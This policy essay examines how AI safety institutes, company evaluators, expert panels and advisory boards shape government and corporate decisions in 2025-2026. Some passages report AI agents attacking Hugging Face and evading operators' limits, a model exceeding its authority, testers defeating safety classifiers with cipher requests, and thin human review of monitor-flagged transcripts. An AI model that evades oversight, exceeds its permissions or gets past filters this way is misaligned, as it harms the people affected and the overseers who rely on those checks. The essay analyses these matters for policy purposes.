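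The weakness is that the company still grants permission and can withdraw it. Evaluators who share an office with the staff they are checking and need the company's goodwill to stay there may be more prone to capture than a government institute with its own budget. If the company has made them sign a confidentiality agreement, they may also be unable to tell anyone about a serious problem they find. A good arrangement would let them report to a regulator or the public without the company's approval and protect them from dismissal for doing so.

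If thezvi's criticism is right, OpenAI has begun to carry out its pledge but gives evaluators narrower access than its employees have. An evaluator with an employee's access can look for problems the company hasn't thought to mention, while one limited to a list of permitted documents depends on whoever wrote the list. OpenAI may have legitimate reasons for this, since each additional person who can reach its most capable models is a security risk. The company could answer the criticism by publishing which systems its evaluators can see and which requests it has refused.

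Elon Musk, who runs xAI, suggested that competing companies test one another's models before release. Competitors have the skill and motive to find faults, but they also have a motive to exaggerate them, and few companies would want a rival studying an unreleased product. Amodei's proposal that companies coordinate on safety standards would need a waiver from competition law, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has said he is "deeply suspicious" of such requests. Anthropic and OpenAI can each embed evaluators without a waiver or the other's cooperation, so neither can blame the law or the other company if it gives evaluators less access than it promised.

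## How much do changes of government and political priority decide?

A request from the White House was enough to interrupt AISI's testing in September 2026. Politicians have far more power over the expert bodies they fund. In 1995, the US Congress used that power to stop funding its own Office of Technology Assessment.

### An expert body whose customers lost power

Congress set up the Office in 1972 so that members would have their own advice on science and technology, instead of depending on the president's agencies and on lobbyists. It produced about 750 studies, on subjects from acid rain to missile defence. A board with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans oversaw it, and its reports usually laid out options without choosing one.

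Many people who used this work thought highly of it. Amo Houghton, a Republican congressman who had run the glassmaker Corning, led the campaign to save the Office and told colleagues they were cutting themselves off from unbiased knowledge. Supporters also said its review of the Social Security Administration's plans to buy computers had saved hundreds of millions of dollars, while the Office cost about $22 million a year. An agency's defenders tend to cite its best results, but Houghton was opposing his own party's leaders and had little to gain by exaggerating.

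The Republicans had won both chambers in November 1994 on a promise to shrink government, and wanted to start with Congress's own budget. They could easily cut the Office without showing that its work was bad. No voters depended on it, and its studies often took more than a year, so a committee might have moved on before it got an answer. Some conservatives also resented the Office's sceptical work on President Reagan's missile defence programme. The House voted to keep a smaller version, but the final budget paid only for closing the Office.

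The balanced board protected the Office less than you might expect. Committee chairs requested many of its studies, and Democrats had chaired every House committee since the Office was founded. When the majority changed, many of the people who knew the Office best lost their say over its budget. A group can produce impartial findings and still depend on one party because that party's members request most of its work.

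### New names in 2025

Governments called their November 2023 meeting at Bletchley the AI Safety Summit, but the follow-up in Paris in February 2025 was the AI Action Summit. Whittlestone recalls in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* that JD Vance, the new US vice-president, told the Paris audience he wasn't there to talk about AI safety. The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's closing statement.

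Three days after the summit, Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed AISI. In June Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, turned the American institute into CAISI, complaining that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The two announcements changed the institutes' work in different ways.

| | AISI, February 2025 | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
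| Dropped | Bias and freedom of speech | No task by name, though "safety" left the title |
| Kept | Research on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons | Voluntary agreements with developers; tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks |
| Added | A team on criminal misuse, working with the Home Office | Checking foreign models for backdoors; tracking international competition; opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation |

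The American tasks were still in force in November 2026, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the centre's latest name. Kyle said AISI's work wouldn't change. That is hard to reconcile with dropping two subjects, although AISI had always concentrated on dangerous capabilities.

Only the American government had just changed hands. Trump had been president for three weeks when the Paris summit took place, but Labour had governed Britain since the previous July, after promising binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models. The election explains the American change fairly well. In Britain the same ministers changed their emphasis, and a likely reason is that they wanted to stay on good terms with Washington.

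### Did the new names weaken the institutes or protect them?

Rachovitsa, who teaches human rights law at the University of Nottingham, argues in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* that these changes did real damage. Rachovitsa defines AI security as protection against attackers, while safety is broader and includes unintended failures and harm to individuals or society. AISI removed phrases such as "unequal outcomes" from its public material, and NIST, CAISI's parent agency, told scientists who worked with the centre to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them. The United States also stayed away from the second and third joint testing exercises of the international network of institutes.

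Rachovitsa's best argument concerns the American centre's focus on "demonstrable risks". If an institute studies only risks that have already been demonstrated, the others will remain speculative because nobody is studying them. A government could then cite the lack of evidence as a reason to keep ignoring them.

The opposite view is that "security" gave the institutes a reason to exist that sceptical politicians would accept. Whittlestone, a policy adviser at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, expects research on AI's capabilities to appeal to governments that care about defence or innovation, even if the researchers' own motive is safety. After February 2025, AISI's funding grew and it kept publishing on self-copying models and loss of control, which supports this view. Those publications also contradict Rachovitsa's claim that AISI came to focus only on narrowly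 defined security risks, though she seems right that research on bias and unequal treatment lost its place on AISI's agenda.

In the United States the centre survived, but it was doing a different job. Slides that NIST (2026) presented in March list five focus areas:

- spreading the use of AI through the American economy;
- shaping conditions abroad so that other countries adopt American AI;
- tracking competition with China;
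- supporting the secure deployment of American AI;
- protecting American AI from adversaries.

Only secure deployment is close to what people usually mean by AI safety. The new name may well have saved the centre, since the new administration had cancelled President Biden's main order on AI on its first day and could have closed the institute too. But an expert body that survives by adopting its government's goals may have little influence over them. The invented group in the first section was in the same position when it recommended what the ministry already intended to do.

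### Interest returns without an election

American priorities changed again in 2026, under the same president. In the three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the government made new testing agreements, Trump issued his order on sharing models, and Anthropic came under export restrictions. The attack on Hugging Face followed in July.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed the White House accord. The companies agreed to let independent auditors assess whether their systems work as intended, and to try to stop their AI tools from hacking other systems, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The accord was voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". Six weeks later, his administration still hadn't said how it would monitor compliance.

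The accord gives safety staff inside the companies something to quote, and auditors could become important if they publish what they find. But it isn't yet a commitment that outsiders can check. Trump had repeatedly called warnings about AI a hoax, so he may have wanted mainly to show worried voters that he was doing something. Boswell would call that a symbolic use of the safety researchers' concerns.

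The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official communications wherever the law allowed. CAISI was renamed for the second time in about sixteen months, becoming the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. Its head is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former Wall Street lawyer with no background in the technology industry, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". The Force has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Its charter also includes reviewing how developers report breaches and hacks,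 and finding ways to strengthen the federal response under existing powers, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*.

The phrase "existing powers" probably limits the Force's recommendations most, because it steers members away from asking Congress for a law. Within those limits, the Force told developers to report security incidents only five days after Trump announced its creation. The president and his general view of regulation were the same as in 2025. Incidents seem to have changed American policy at least as much as the previous election had.

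### CAISSI's part in these decisions

The government's testing centre had no permanent head for most of this period. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Raman also had to run the rest of NIST. A permanent director would have had time to attend the meetings that autumn, though he or she might not have won every argument.

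CAISI had voluntary agreements with AI developers and an understanding with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, to help evaluate AI during procurement. According to NIST, it also had a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit, and had done joint work with AISI. The procurement agreement may be the most useful, because a purchasing office has to decide whether to buy and the centre's results could feed into that existing routine. DellaVigna and colleagues found that evidence had the most effect when it fed into existing routines.

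By November, CAISSI seems to have stopped publishing reports on how particular AI systems perform. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press investigation, reported more broadly that the centre had "stopped publishing its research". But on 16 October it released ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing, which it had written with the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency. Members of Congress started asking about the lack of performance reports in August. In late November the latest assessment on CAISSI's own page was still of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June. Its other prominent evaluation of the year was of DeepSeek V4 Pro, also a Chinese model. The government had published much less about the American systems that had been breaking into other people's computers than about Chinese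 systems.

Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre. Critics worried that under the reported arrangement, political appointees would soften or bury findings that the industry disliked. Others hoped that being closer to the president would bring the centre more attention and money, as closeness to Sunak apparently had for AISI's forerunner.

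The comparison with Sunak is weaker than it looks, because he wanted his researchers to find out about the risks and publicised their work. An informal reporting line lets White House staff hear a finding early and decide who else hears it. CAISSI may have had more influence once it stopped publishing, since on Boswell's account an organisation that uses research to make decisions has no particular reason to publicise it. It may also have had none. Emails that showed White House staff changing a release date, or a draft report, would show which is true.

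The Super Intelligence Force did bypass the centre in formal authority. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Besides Clayton, its named leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. Nobody from CAISSI, NIST or the Commerce Department is on the list, although CAISSI is supposed to be industry's main contact in government for testing. White House offices had also handled the summer's decisions about who could use the newest models.

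CAISSI kept a technical role, explaining how to handle incidents while others decided what companies had to do. Its October guidance covers agents that act without instruction and get round their operators' limits, and it advises developers to confirm that they have contained an agent before letting it resume work. This is close to the loss-of-control problem that the phrase "demonstrable risks" had seemed to push aside, and which the Hugging Face incident had since demonstrated. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes every practice as voluntary, including notifying the government, although the Force had said a week earlier that developers must report incidents.

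### What the November elections changed

On 3 November 2026 Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress, which they hadn't held together since early 2023. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) attributes the result mainly to the cost of living and perceived corruption. In *The Congress that could decide AI*, the podcaster Rob Wiblin guesses that AI was the fourth or fifth most important cause of the voter backlash. He wants much stronger AI rules, so he may be inclined to rate it highly. Even if he is right, the prospects for AI policy changed greatly mostly because of voters' views on other issues, as the prospects of the Office of Technology Assessment had in 1994.

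The new members don't take their seats until January 2027, and Trump can still veto their bills. An override needs 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Wiblin counts at least 250 Democrats in the new House and 56 in the Senate, so if every Democrat voted to override, they would still need

290 − 250 = 40 Republicans in the House and 67 − 56 = 11 in the Senate.

The Senate number may be slightly higher, because Wiblin counts Mississippi among the seats that changed hands and NPR's list does not. An ordinary bill needs only 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, which by his count would require four Republicans. He thinks that is probably achievable, since several Republican senators already want Congress to act.

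Wiblin sees four ways to make progress despite the veto. Congress could pass measures that both parties like, such as better protection of AI models against theft. It could question nominees for government jobs about AI, and it could make company staff answer questions under oath. It could also add provisions to bills that a president can hardly refuse to sign, such as those funding the government and the military. He thinks the most obvious provision to add is proper funding for CAISI.

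Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment by withdrawing its funding, and it could use the same power over budgets to rescue CAISI. The centre's $10 million a year is less than half what the Office cost in 1995, even before adjusting for inflation. But money alone would give the White House a better-staffed adviser while leaving Congress and the public no better informed. If lawmakers want the centre to influence anyone outside the White House, they would do better to attach a condition to the money, such as requiring the centre to publish a summary of each evaluation within a fixed time.

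Hearings are probably the most immediate change. From January, Democratic committee chairs can demand documents about the summer's incidents and ask why CAISSI's reports stopped. This might produce the evidence about influence that is missing now. It could also hurt the centre, because the president's officials may stop asking for its findings if committees use them against him.

### Britain's missing bill

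Britain shows that generous funding and a promise to legislate don't necessarily produce a law. By September 2026 the Labour government still had no bill on frontier AI, even after a change of prime minister that July.

AISI's job never included proposing laws, so the lack of a bill is weak evidence about its influence. The obstacles were political, since ministers wanted AI companies to invest in Britain and the country depended on American goodwill for access to American models. Ministers believed a strict law could put both at risk.

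AISI's success may even have made the delay easier to defend. A minister asked why there is no law can point to a respected institute that tests models before release and say that legislation should wait for its findings. There is no direct evidence that anyone in government reasoned this way, but the papers on the bill would be worth checking, because if anyone did, more money for a safety group reduced the pressure for the policy that many of its supporters wanted.

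### What to do when governments aren't interested

Whittlestone, writing in the low period after Paris, suggests three paths and would like people working on AI safety policy to pursue all of them at once.

Her first path is to raise interest by taking better arguments to decision-makers or the public, though she says this has limits. Wiblin thinks two events did the most to build support in Congress: the Hugging Face hacks, and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone. Coxon's resignation was a kind of argument, so persuasion has some role. But researchers had given similar warnings for years, and they were taken much more seriously after AI agents attacked a real company.

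The second path is to accept the current level of interest and look for policies that reduce AI risks while also serving a government's other goals. Her examples are preparing for crises, improving government monitoring of what AI can do, and developing technologies that defend against AI's dangers, such as faster vaccine development. She insists that the second benefit be genuine, because advocates who disguise a safety policy as something else will lose people's trust. AISI's move towards security suggests that this path works, but also that it excludes policies without a second benefit. Work on bias had none that ministers wanted in 2025, and they dropped it. A limit on how powerful a model may become would be even harder to present as a way of promoting growth.

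The third path is to prepare for the next rise in interest, for instance by drafting regulation that has no chance today. This is Kingdon's advice about policy windows, and the events of 2026 support it fairly well. A White House plan called for work on AI incidents in July 2025, and NIST held a workshop on them with more than 400 participants on 14 May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. When the government needed something to say about runaway agents in October, CAISI could build on that work. Other groups surely had drafts of binding rules ready that autumn too, but Trump opposed such rules and chose a voluntary accord, so the drafts didn't help.

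The three paths can also conflict. An organisation that has spent two years telling ministers that AI testing is good for innovation may be less convincing when it asks them to slow innovation down. Whittlestone thinks any one organisation would be unlikely to succeed at doing everything and recommends that several coordinate. Dividing the work would help, with some groups campaigning and others keeping officials' trust.

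Her advice suits think tanks better than it suits AISI or CAISSI, whose staff can't campaign publicly against their own ministers' priorities. They can still choose which tests to build while political interest is low. AISI was measuring whether models could copy themselves when neither government wanted to talk about safety, and it had two years of results by the time a prime minister asked.

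## Do expert panels and outside advisory boards change decisions?

Governments and companies sometimes ask panels of outside experts for advice. Most of these experts have another job to go back to, so they can openly oppose an administration in a way that staff at the American government's AI testing centre can't. In the best-documented case, California's governor rejected an AI safety bill, asked experts what to do instead, and signed a different bill a year later.

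### California's second attempt

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the largest models to write safety protocols before training, be able to shut a model down completely, and hire an outside auditor. It would also have banned releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set up a state board to oversee the rules. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He agreed with Wiener that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, but wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science".

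Newsom then asked for a report from Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. Their Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models published a draft in March 2025 and received more than 60 responses. The final version that June, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), does not argue for or against any bill, but it is fairly specific about what a good law would contain.

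An early draft of Wiener's next bill, SB 53, reproduced by LegiPlex, declared only an intention to pass safeguards for frontier models, possibly using the group's findings. By the time the state Senate passed the bill, it included whistleblower protections and plans for a public computing cluster, both from SB 1047. On 8 July, three weeks after the group's final report, Wiener added requirements to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that month, describes the bill as an attempt to implement the group's recommendations.

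| Subject | The group's recommendation | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety practices | Developers should disclose risks and safeguards | Publish a safety protocol, with redactions | The largest developers publish a framework and summarise each new model's risk assessments |
| Outside testing | Independent evaluation, with legal protection for researchers | Compulsory audits | No audits or researcher protection; the largest developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
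| Whistleblowers | Protect them; consider including contractors and dangers that break no law | Protect employees who report violations | Protect staff who work on serious safety risks, including when they report dangers that break no law; leave out contractors |
| Incidents | Developers must report and users may; start with a narrow definition | Developers report within 72 hours | Developers report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; the public may report |
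| Who has to comply | Don't rely on computing power alone; avoid generic tests of company size; keep the rule adaptable | Test of computing power and training cost, which a state board could update | Test of computing power, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue; a state department suggests updates |

Every row has a counterpart in SB 1047, so the group didn't supply SB 53 with new ideas, but it seems to have helped decide which of the earlier bill's provisions SB 53 kept. The group didn't recommend SB 1047's shutdown requirement, ban on risky releases or oversight board, and SB 53 contains none of them. However, Wiener might have dropped them anyway, because industry had fought SB 1047 hard.

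The group also asked that developers disclose where they get their training data and how people use the finished models, which neither bill required. California had already passed a separate law on training data. The group had found developers more secretive about use than about any other subject, with an average transparency score of 15%, but the legislature did not address this.

### What happened to the audits

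In July the committee strengthened the bill with several more of the group's recommendations. It added yearly outside audits, starting in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to develop. By September legislators had removed the audits. In a second analysis under the same title, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed this among the changes made "to address opposition concerns", along with the removal of contractors from the whistleblower protections.

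The law's preamble also shows the cut, though it repeats several of the group's principles almost word for word. Bommasani and colleagues had named three key instruments for transparency: whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, reads "Whistleblower protections and public-facing information sharing are key instruments to increase transparency," which is the group's sentence with third-party evaluations removed. The group had enough authority to get audits into the bill, but not enough to keep them there once companies objected. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticizes the law because enforcement now depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the state attorney general's suspicions.

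The revenue test also fits poorly with the advice. Bommasani and colleagues cautioned against ordinary measures of company size because a small developer, such as China's DeepSeek, can build a very influential model. They accepted that a test of headcount or revenue might suit a law meant to spare startups. Under SB 53, a developer with less than $500 million in revenue only has to publish basic facts about a new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses, however powerful the model is. It still has to report serious incidents.

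Some of the September cuts came closer to the group's advice. It had recommended starting with a tightly defined set of harms, so that officials wouldn't lose important reports among trivial ones. The final law covers the theft of a model, or loss of control over one, only if somebody dies or is injured. An attack like the one on Hugging Face in July 2026, which injured nobody, might well not qualify.

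### How much credit the group deserves

The group may deserve credit for the whole law if Newsom would otherwise have vetoed any new bill, but it influenced only some of the details if he and Wiener would have settled on a disclosure law anyway.

Newsom would have found it awkward to veto a bill that followed a report he had commissioned. When he signed SB 53, he spoke of California shaping "well-balanced AI policies beyond our borders", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Bommasani and colleagues had used almost the same phrase. But Newsom had objected to SB 1047 partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, and SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations. That objection can't have been decisive. The lighter burden on companies probably mattered more. SB 1047 would have allowed a first penalty of up to 10% of the cost of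 the computing used in training if a model caused serious harm, which for a model that took $100 million of computing is

0.10 × $100 million = $10 million.

The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

Newsom may also have wanted a disclosure law from the start and used the experts to lend it authority, which Boswell would call substantiating use. He chose both the experts and the question. Even so, the group's influence on the text is better documented than AISI's influence on British ministers. Within three weeks of the report, a bill changed in the direction the report had recommended, and the changes became law. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), also says the law adopts key elements of the report. My best estimate is that the group mostly made a modest law acceptable to the governor and had a smaller effect on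 what the law requires.

### Three international panels

The California group advised a governor who had a decision to make. International panels report to many governments at once, and most of these panels may not recommend policy.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel | EU scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it? | Yoshua Bengio chairs; 30 countries, the OECD, the EU and the UN nominate advisers | The General Assembly, from the secretary-general's list | The European Commission |
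| May it recommend policy? | No | No | It advises the AI Office and can send alerts about particular models |
| Who must respond? | Nobody | Nobody | The Office receives alerts but decides whether to act |
| Documented effect | Shaped the reasoning behind SB 53 | None yet on a particular decision | Served as an example in California; no alert is publicly known to have changed a decision |

Ideas from the International AI Safety Report reached California's law indirectly. Bommasani and colleagues based their account of AI's abilities and risks on the first edition, published in January 2025. They also adopted its idea of an "evidence dilemma", in which early rules may prove useless but waiting for proof may leave society unprepared. They concluded that laws should help produce evidence, for example through incident reports. The Assembly committee then quoted the dilemma on the first page of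 its July analysis, in reply to critics who thought the evidence was too weak to justify regulation. The law's preamble also includes the first edition's list of risks with growing evidence, including AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control.

This is conceptual use, which is rarely possible to trace from document to document. The second edition came out in February 2026 and has had less time to influence legislation.

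The spread of an idea can make agreement look wider than it is. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) also describes the evidence dilemma, but Bengio co-chairs that panel and reviewed the draft of the California report. Haas would call this an epistemic community. The three panels shouldn't be counted as having reached the same view independently.

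Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, traces the UN panel to a recommendation from an earlier advisory body to the secretary-general. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members to three-year terms the following February. They serve in a personal capacity, control what goes into their reports, and must be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive".

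Despite those limits, the United States and Paraguay voted against the appointments, while 117 countries voted in favour, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). Two of the panel's members are nevertheless American.

The panel's first report covers health, farming, jobs, children's safety, human rights and much else. Weiss thought research changed decisions most directly when it supplied the information a particular choice required, and a report for every government can't do that for many of them. The report may be more useful to countries that have no testing institute of their own. The panel notes that most countries lack the expertise to assess frontier models, so a reliable summary could help their officials considerably.

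The EU's scientific panel has a more direct route to influencing decisions. Its members must be independent of AI developers. They can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if they suspect that a model poses a specific risk in the EU, or that it should fall under the stricter rules for the most powerful models even though it is below the computing threshold. The Office may then use its powers to investigate.

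Bommasani and colleagues cited this panel as a way to keep a law's thresholds up to date, and the Assembly committee quoted the passage to explain SB 53. The July version of the bill let California's attorney general change the definition of a large developer. The final law instead has the state's technology department send the legislature nonbinding recommendations every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

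### Google's council and Axon's board

Companies have also appointed outside experts who have less authority than the directors who oversee OpenAI and Anthropic. On 26 March 2019, Google announced a council of eight outsiders to advise it on the ethics of AI, including face recognition. One was Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove her because of her views on transgender people and immigrants, and another member withdrew. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met.

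We can't tell from this episode how Google would have treated the council's advice, because the council never gave any. The problem was legitimacy in Cash and colleagues' sense. Many of the staff who would have had to work with the advice didn't accept the council's members, though Google could reasonably argue that a company with conservative users should hear from conservatives.

Axon, the American maker of Taser stun guns and a leading supplier of police body cameras, got much more out of the ethics board it set up in 2018. In its first report, in June 2019, the board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify using it on body cameras. Axon agreed not to sell cameras with face matching for the time being, which could have cost it sales in a possible market.

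The board was one influence among several. Civil rights groups had been pressing Axon about face recognition for a year, and San Francisco had banned its own agencies from using it a month before the report. Still, Axon consulted the board before committing to the product and followed its advice. Axon held back for more than six years, until December 2025, when police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing its cameras that compare faces with a watch list.

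In spring 2022, Axon's advisory board voted 8 to 4 against even a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. On 2 June, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, the company's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced plans to develop such drones to stop school shootings. Within days, Axon had paused the project and nine of the board's twelve members had resigned.

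This case fits Kingdon's account of policy windows well. A crisis created demand for a solution, and Smith had one ready, the idea his advisers had just rejected. A group that prepares for the next crisis has to expect its opponents to prepare for it too.

The resignations may have achieved more than the vote. Axon went ahead despite the board's 8–4 vote against the plan, but stopped when most of the members were about to resign publicly. Many other people were criticising the plan by then, so the members can't be given all the credit. They could use this threat only once, and by resigning they gave up their say over Axon's later products.

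### Features that make advice harder to ignore

These cases are too few and too different to isolate the effect of any one feature. California's group had several advantages at once, most obviously a client who had asked the question and would have to decide how to respond. Axon was in the same position on face recognition. But a leader who asks for advice may already be inclined to act, so the request may predict influence without causing it.

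California's experts also reported at a good time. They published a draft in March and a final report in June, while Wiener could still amend a bill that the legislature would vote on in September. If they had reported a year later, he would probably have written the law without their advice. Good timing wasn't enough for Axon's board. It gave its advice on armed drones before the announcement, but Smith disregarded it.

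None of these panels could require a full, reasoned reply. America's National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, has that power over the transportation secretary, who must answer its recommendations in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. A similar rule in California would have required someone to explain why the group was wrong about outside evaluation. Legislators could still have cut the audits, but "opposition concerns" would have seemed a weak explanation. SB 53 places a similar duty on companies by requiring large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of making a material change to their safety frameworks.

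Expert panels find it harder to choose their own topics when they have a committed client. Bommasani and colleagues kept to what they understood Governor Newsom to have asked for, so they left out AI's effects on jobs and the environmental impact of data centres. This made their report easier to turn into a bill, but it also let Newsom decide which problems the experts would examine. The UN panel has far more freedom to choose topics, but no particular client is waiting for its findings.

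The EU's alerts are a promising compromise. The panel can warn the AI Office about a problem that no official has asked about, and the Office has the power to investigate. But the AI Act doesn't require it to, so the panel's influence will depend on how the Office treats the first alert that a large developer disputes.

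## Why do these groups count for more on some issues than on others?

A group's subject can limit its influence before anyone looks at the quality of its research. California's expert group left jobs out of its report because it didn't think the governor had asked about them. AISI dropped bias as a subject in 2025 but kept cyberattacks and biological weapons. Safety research groups have the clearest results on cyberattacks and biological weapons, and very few on jobs or the pace of AI development. A plausible reason is that companies can act on the first two fairly cheaply.

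The issues are easier to compare if the first section's ranks of evidence are numbered. Level 1 is a citation, level 2 is consultation before the decision, level 3 is a changed decision, and level 4 is a change that outlasts the next product cycle or election. A high level means the effect is well documented, not that it was large.

### Cyberattacks and loss of control

The best-documented effect on cyberattack policy is OpenAI's restriction of GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cyber functions, after its own tests led it to rate the model Critical. OpenAI released the model's successor with stricter filters, so the restriction lasted through a product cycle and just reaches level 4, although that cycle was only 11 weeks long. By comparison, AISI's evaluation of Mythos Preview affected the timing and tone of a ministers' letter more than the letter's content.

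The government institutes have had a less visible effect on safeguards. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) report in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that Anthropic and OpenAI gave AISI and CAISI non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that block dangerous questions and answers. The institutes' testers found several ways around the filters, including requests written in cipher, and the companies used the findings to strengthen them. This is level 3, though the evidence comes from the companies' own accounts.

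Cyber findings are also useful to public bodies and AI companies in work they already do. In the United States, the cybersecurity agency and the Energy Department already assess how AI could endanger power grids and other critical networks, according to *The US AI policy landscape*, a careers guide from 80,000 Hours. In Britain, Ofcom could tell operators to consider AISI's results under their existing security duties. AI companies want to fix security flaws anyway, since attackers may use those flaws against them.

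Loss of control reaches level 3 because OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests showed the model exceeding its authority. But within about a week of confirming that decision, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The three said OpenAI had used pretexts to punish them for speaking out or working with outside researchers. OpenAI said they had broken clear rules on sensitive information, but that it agreed with the recommendations they made in an open letter after leaving.

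Outsiders can't settle this dispute without seeing what information the researchers shared. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* says Korbak had been one of the more outspoken people at OpenAI about how hard Astra was to monitor. The researchers warned that their former colleagues had become more afraid to speak, which could be true even if the dismissals were justified. A company can accept a safety finding about one model and still make it riskier for its staff to report the next one.

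The evidence on loss of control is also much harder to interpret than the evidence on hacking. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, note that standard tests recently failed to distinguish models in normal use from models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. People also see very little of what AI agents do inside the companies. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, at most two in every thousand, and staff read about 50 of them. The share that a person reads is therefore about

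50 / 100,000 × 2 / 1,000 = 1 in 1,000,000.

Most of the unread transcripts are probably routine programming, so the number is less alarming than it looks. But with so many unread, safety staff depend on other AI systems to flag which ones to check. Pistillo and colleagues work for Apollo Research, whose business is testing models and which would probably gain from stricter oversight. They acknowledge that people still decide when to train and release models.

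Loss of control has some legal backing. California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from using models internally and to send the state quarterly summaries. The EU's code of practice calls for information on how developers use a model to build and check other models. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither specifies what a company must disclose about internal use, so a company could probably comply without telling officials much.

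### Biology: precaution before proof

On biological weapons, companies acted before anyone had good evidence that their models helped novices in a laboratory. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than its earlier models, because its tests could no longer rule out that the model would give dangerous help. OpenAI took a similar step that July with ChatGPT agent. Both companies called these measures precautions and did not claim to have shown that their models would give such help.

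This is level 4 evidence of influence because staff reported a test result, a written rule linked that result to safeguards, and the companies applied those safeguards. Sixteen months later, in November 2026, OpenAI was still rating a new model High for biology and chemistry.

The best experiment on the question began after Anthropic had acted. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks attempting tasks that together model how to make a virus from its known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

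Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main outcome measured. The difference is far from statistically significant. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

Other results suggest that AI gave modest help. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of the usual standard for significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They designed that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

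The trial's biggest weakness is that so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. With the success rates they actually saw, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so doubling them from a base of 6.6% gives

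2 × 0.066 / 0.934 ≈ 0.141, and 0.141 / 1.141 ≈ 12.4%.

Even if AI nearly doubled the share of novices who finished, a trial of this size would miss the effect about two times in three.

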